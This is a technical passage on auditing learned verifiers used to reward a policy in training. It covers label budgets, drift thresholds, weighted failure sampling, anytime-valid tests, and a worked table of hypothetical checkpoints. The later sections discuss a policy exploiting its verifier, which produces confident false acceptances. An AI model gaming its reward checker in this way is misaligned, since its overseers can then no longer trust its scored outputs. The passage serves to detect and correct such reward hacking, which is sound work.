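The verifier in the running example judges whole solutions, so the label for overall correctness is the right one. The audit can still include too few incorrect solutions. A policy that is right 95% of the time writes only 100 incorrect solutions in 2,000, and a verifier can accept most of them and still have a low total error. The procedure therefore includes a separate check on incorrect solutions.

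1. Log the full problem and output, the sampling settings and token probabilities, the versions of the policy and verifier, and the score and threshold. Also log how many candidates the output competed against, what rewarded the policy in training, and who labelled the output under which instructions. Keep a stock of labelled failures of every known kind.

2. Buy labels whenever the policy is replaced, the graders' instructions change or the KL divergence exceeds about 0.04 nats. That is enough drift, in the worst case, to raise an error of 1% to 5%. Most useful training runs will exceed it.

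3. Draw a random sample from the outputs that people or training will actually use, after any selection, with one output per problem. Hide the policy's name and the verifier's verdict from the graders. For the 5% limit, start with 153 labels.

4. Draw a separate sample of likely failures, such as outputs with very large weights and accepted solutions to problems that the old policy almost never solved. To include these in an overall error rate, divide each one's contribution by its probability of selection.

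5. Keep the verifier if it passes the random test and still rejects enough of the incorrect solutions for its purpose. Otherwise retrain it, withhold its verdict on some outputs, or stop using it.

Choosing which cases to label more carefully may not help much with step 3. *Who Drifted* (2026) cites a proof by Sfyraki and Wang that, when a model's predictions supplement the labels, sampling the most uncertain cases is asymptotically no better than a fixed budget for estimating an average. The paper's own adaptive trigger only matched a fixed budget on the faintest drift. Selective checking is more promising for correcting individual verdicts. *AURA* (2026) tested a method that chooses which of a judge's verdicts people should check. With a budget of about 3%, it mostly matched or beat the baselines, some of which used 20% or more.

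If developers test a verifier after every few labels and stop the first time it passes, a bad verifier gets many chances to pass by luck. They can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance or using an anytime-valid method, whose error guarantee holds however often they check the results. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests such a method with expected budgets of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 human labels.

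Suppose the developers label 153 solutions from each checkpoint, with these imaginary results.

| Checkpoint | Value of 2,000 held-out old labels | Mistakes in 153 fresh labels | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | about 270 | 1 | Keep |
| 3 nats | about 5 | 9, of which 8 involve a new method | Abstain on the new method and retrain |
| 10 nats | practically none | 24, mostly false acceptances with high scores | Stop and replace |

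At 1 nat the verifier passes, and its error is below about 3% with 95% confidence. The weighted old labels give a second estimate, which should roughly agree with the first. If the policy trained against this verifier, the developers should still do step 4, because one mistake in 153 doesn't rule out a small group of problems on which nearly every accepted solution is wrong.

At 3 nats the error is about 6%, but the verifier misjudged only one of the 122 solutions that used familiar methods. The developers can have people check solutions that use the new method and keep the verifier for the rest. They chose this split after seeing the mistakes, so they should confirm it with new labels. If the verifier misjudges at most one of 93 new solutions that use familiar methods, that would again show an error below 5%. Meanwhile, they can label several hundred solutions that use the new method and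 retrain the verifier on these and the old data, including the stock of failures. They then need another 153 labels, not used in training, to test the retrained verifier.

The verifier misjudges about 16% of the 10-nat checkpoint's solutions, and its mistakes are concentrated where it is most confident. The developers should stop using it to accept solutions or reward the policy, and either return to the last checkpoint that passed the audit or use exact answer checks where they exist. Retraining on the verifier's own verdicts would repeat its mistakes, as it did for the image judge, so a replacement needs labels from graders or exact checks. If the replacement will supply the reward, the developers should audit it again during training, using solutions the policy writes as it trains on that reward.
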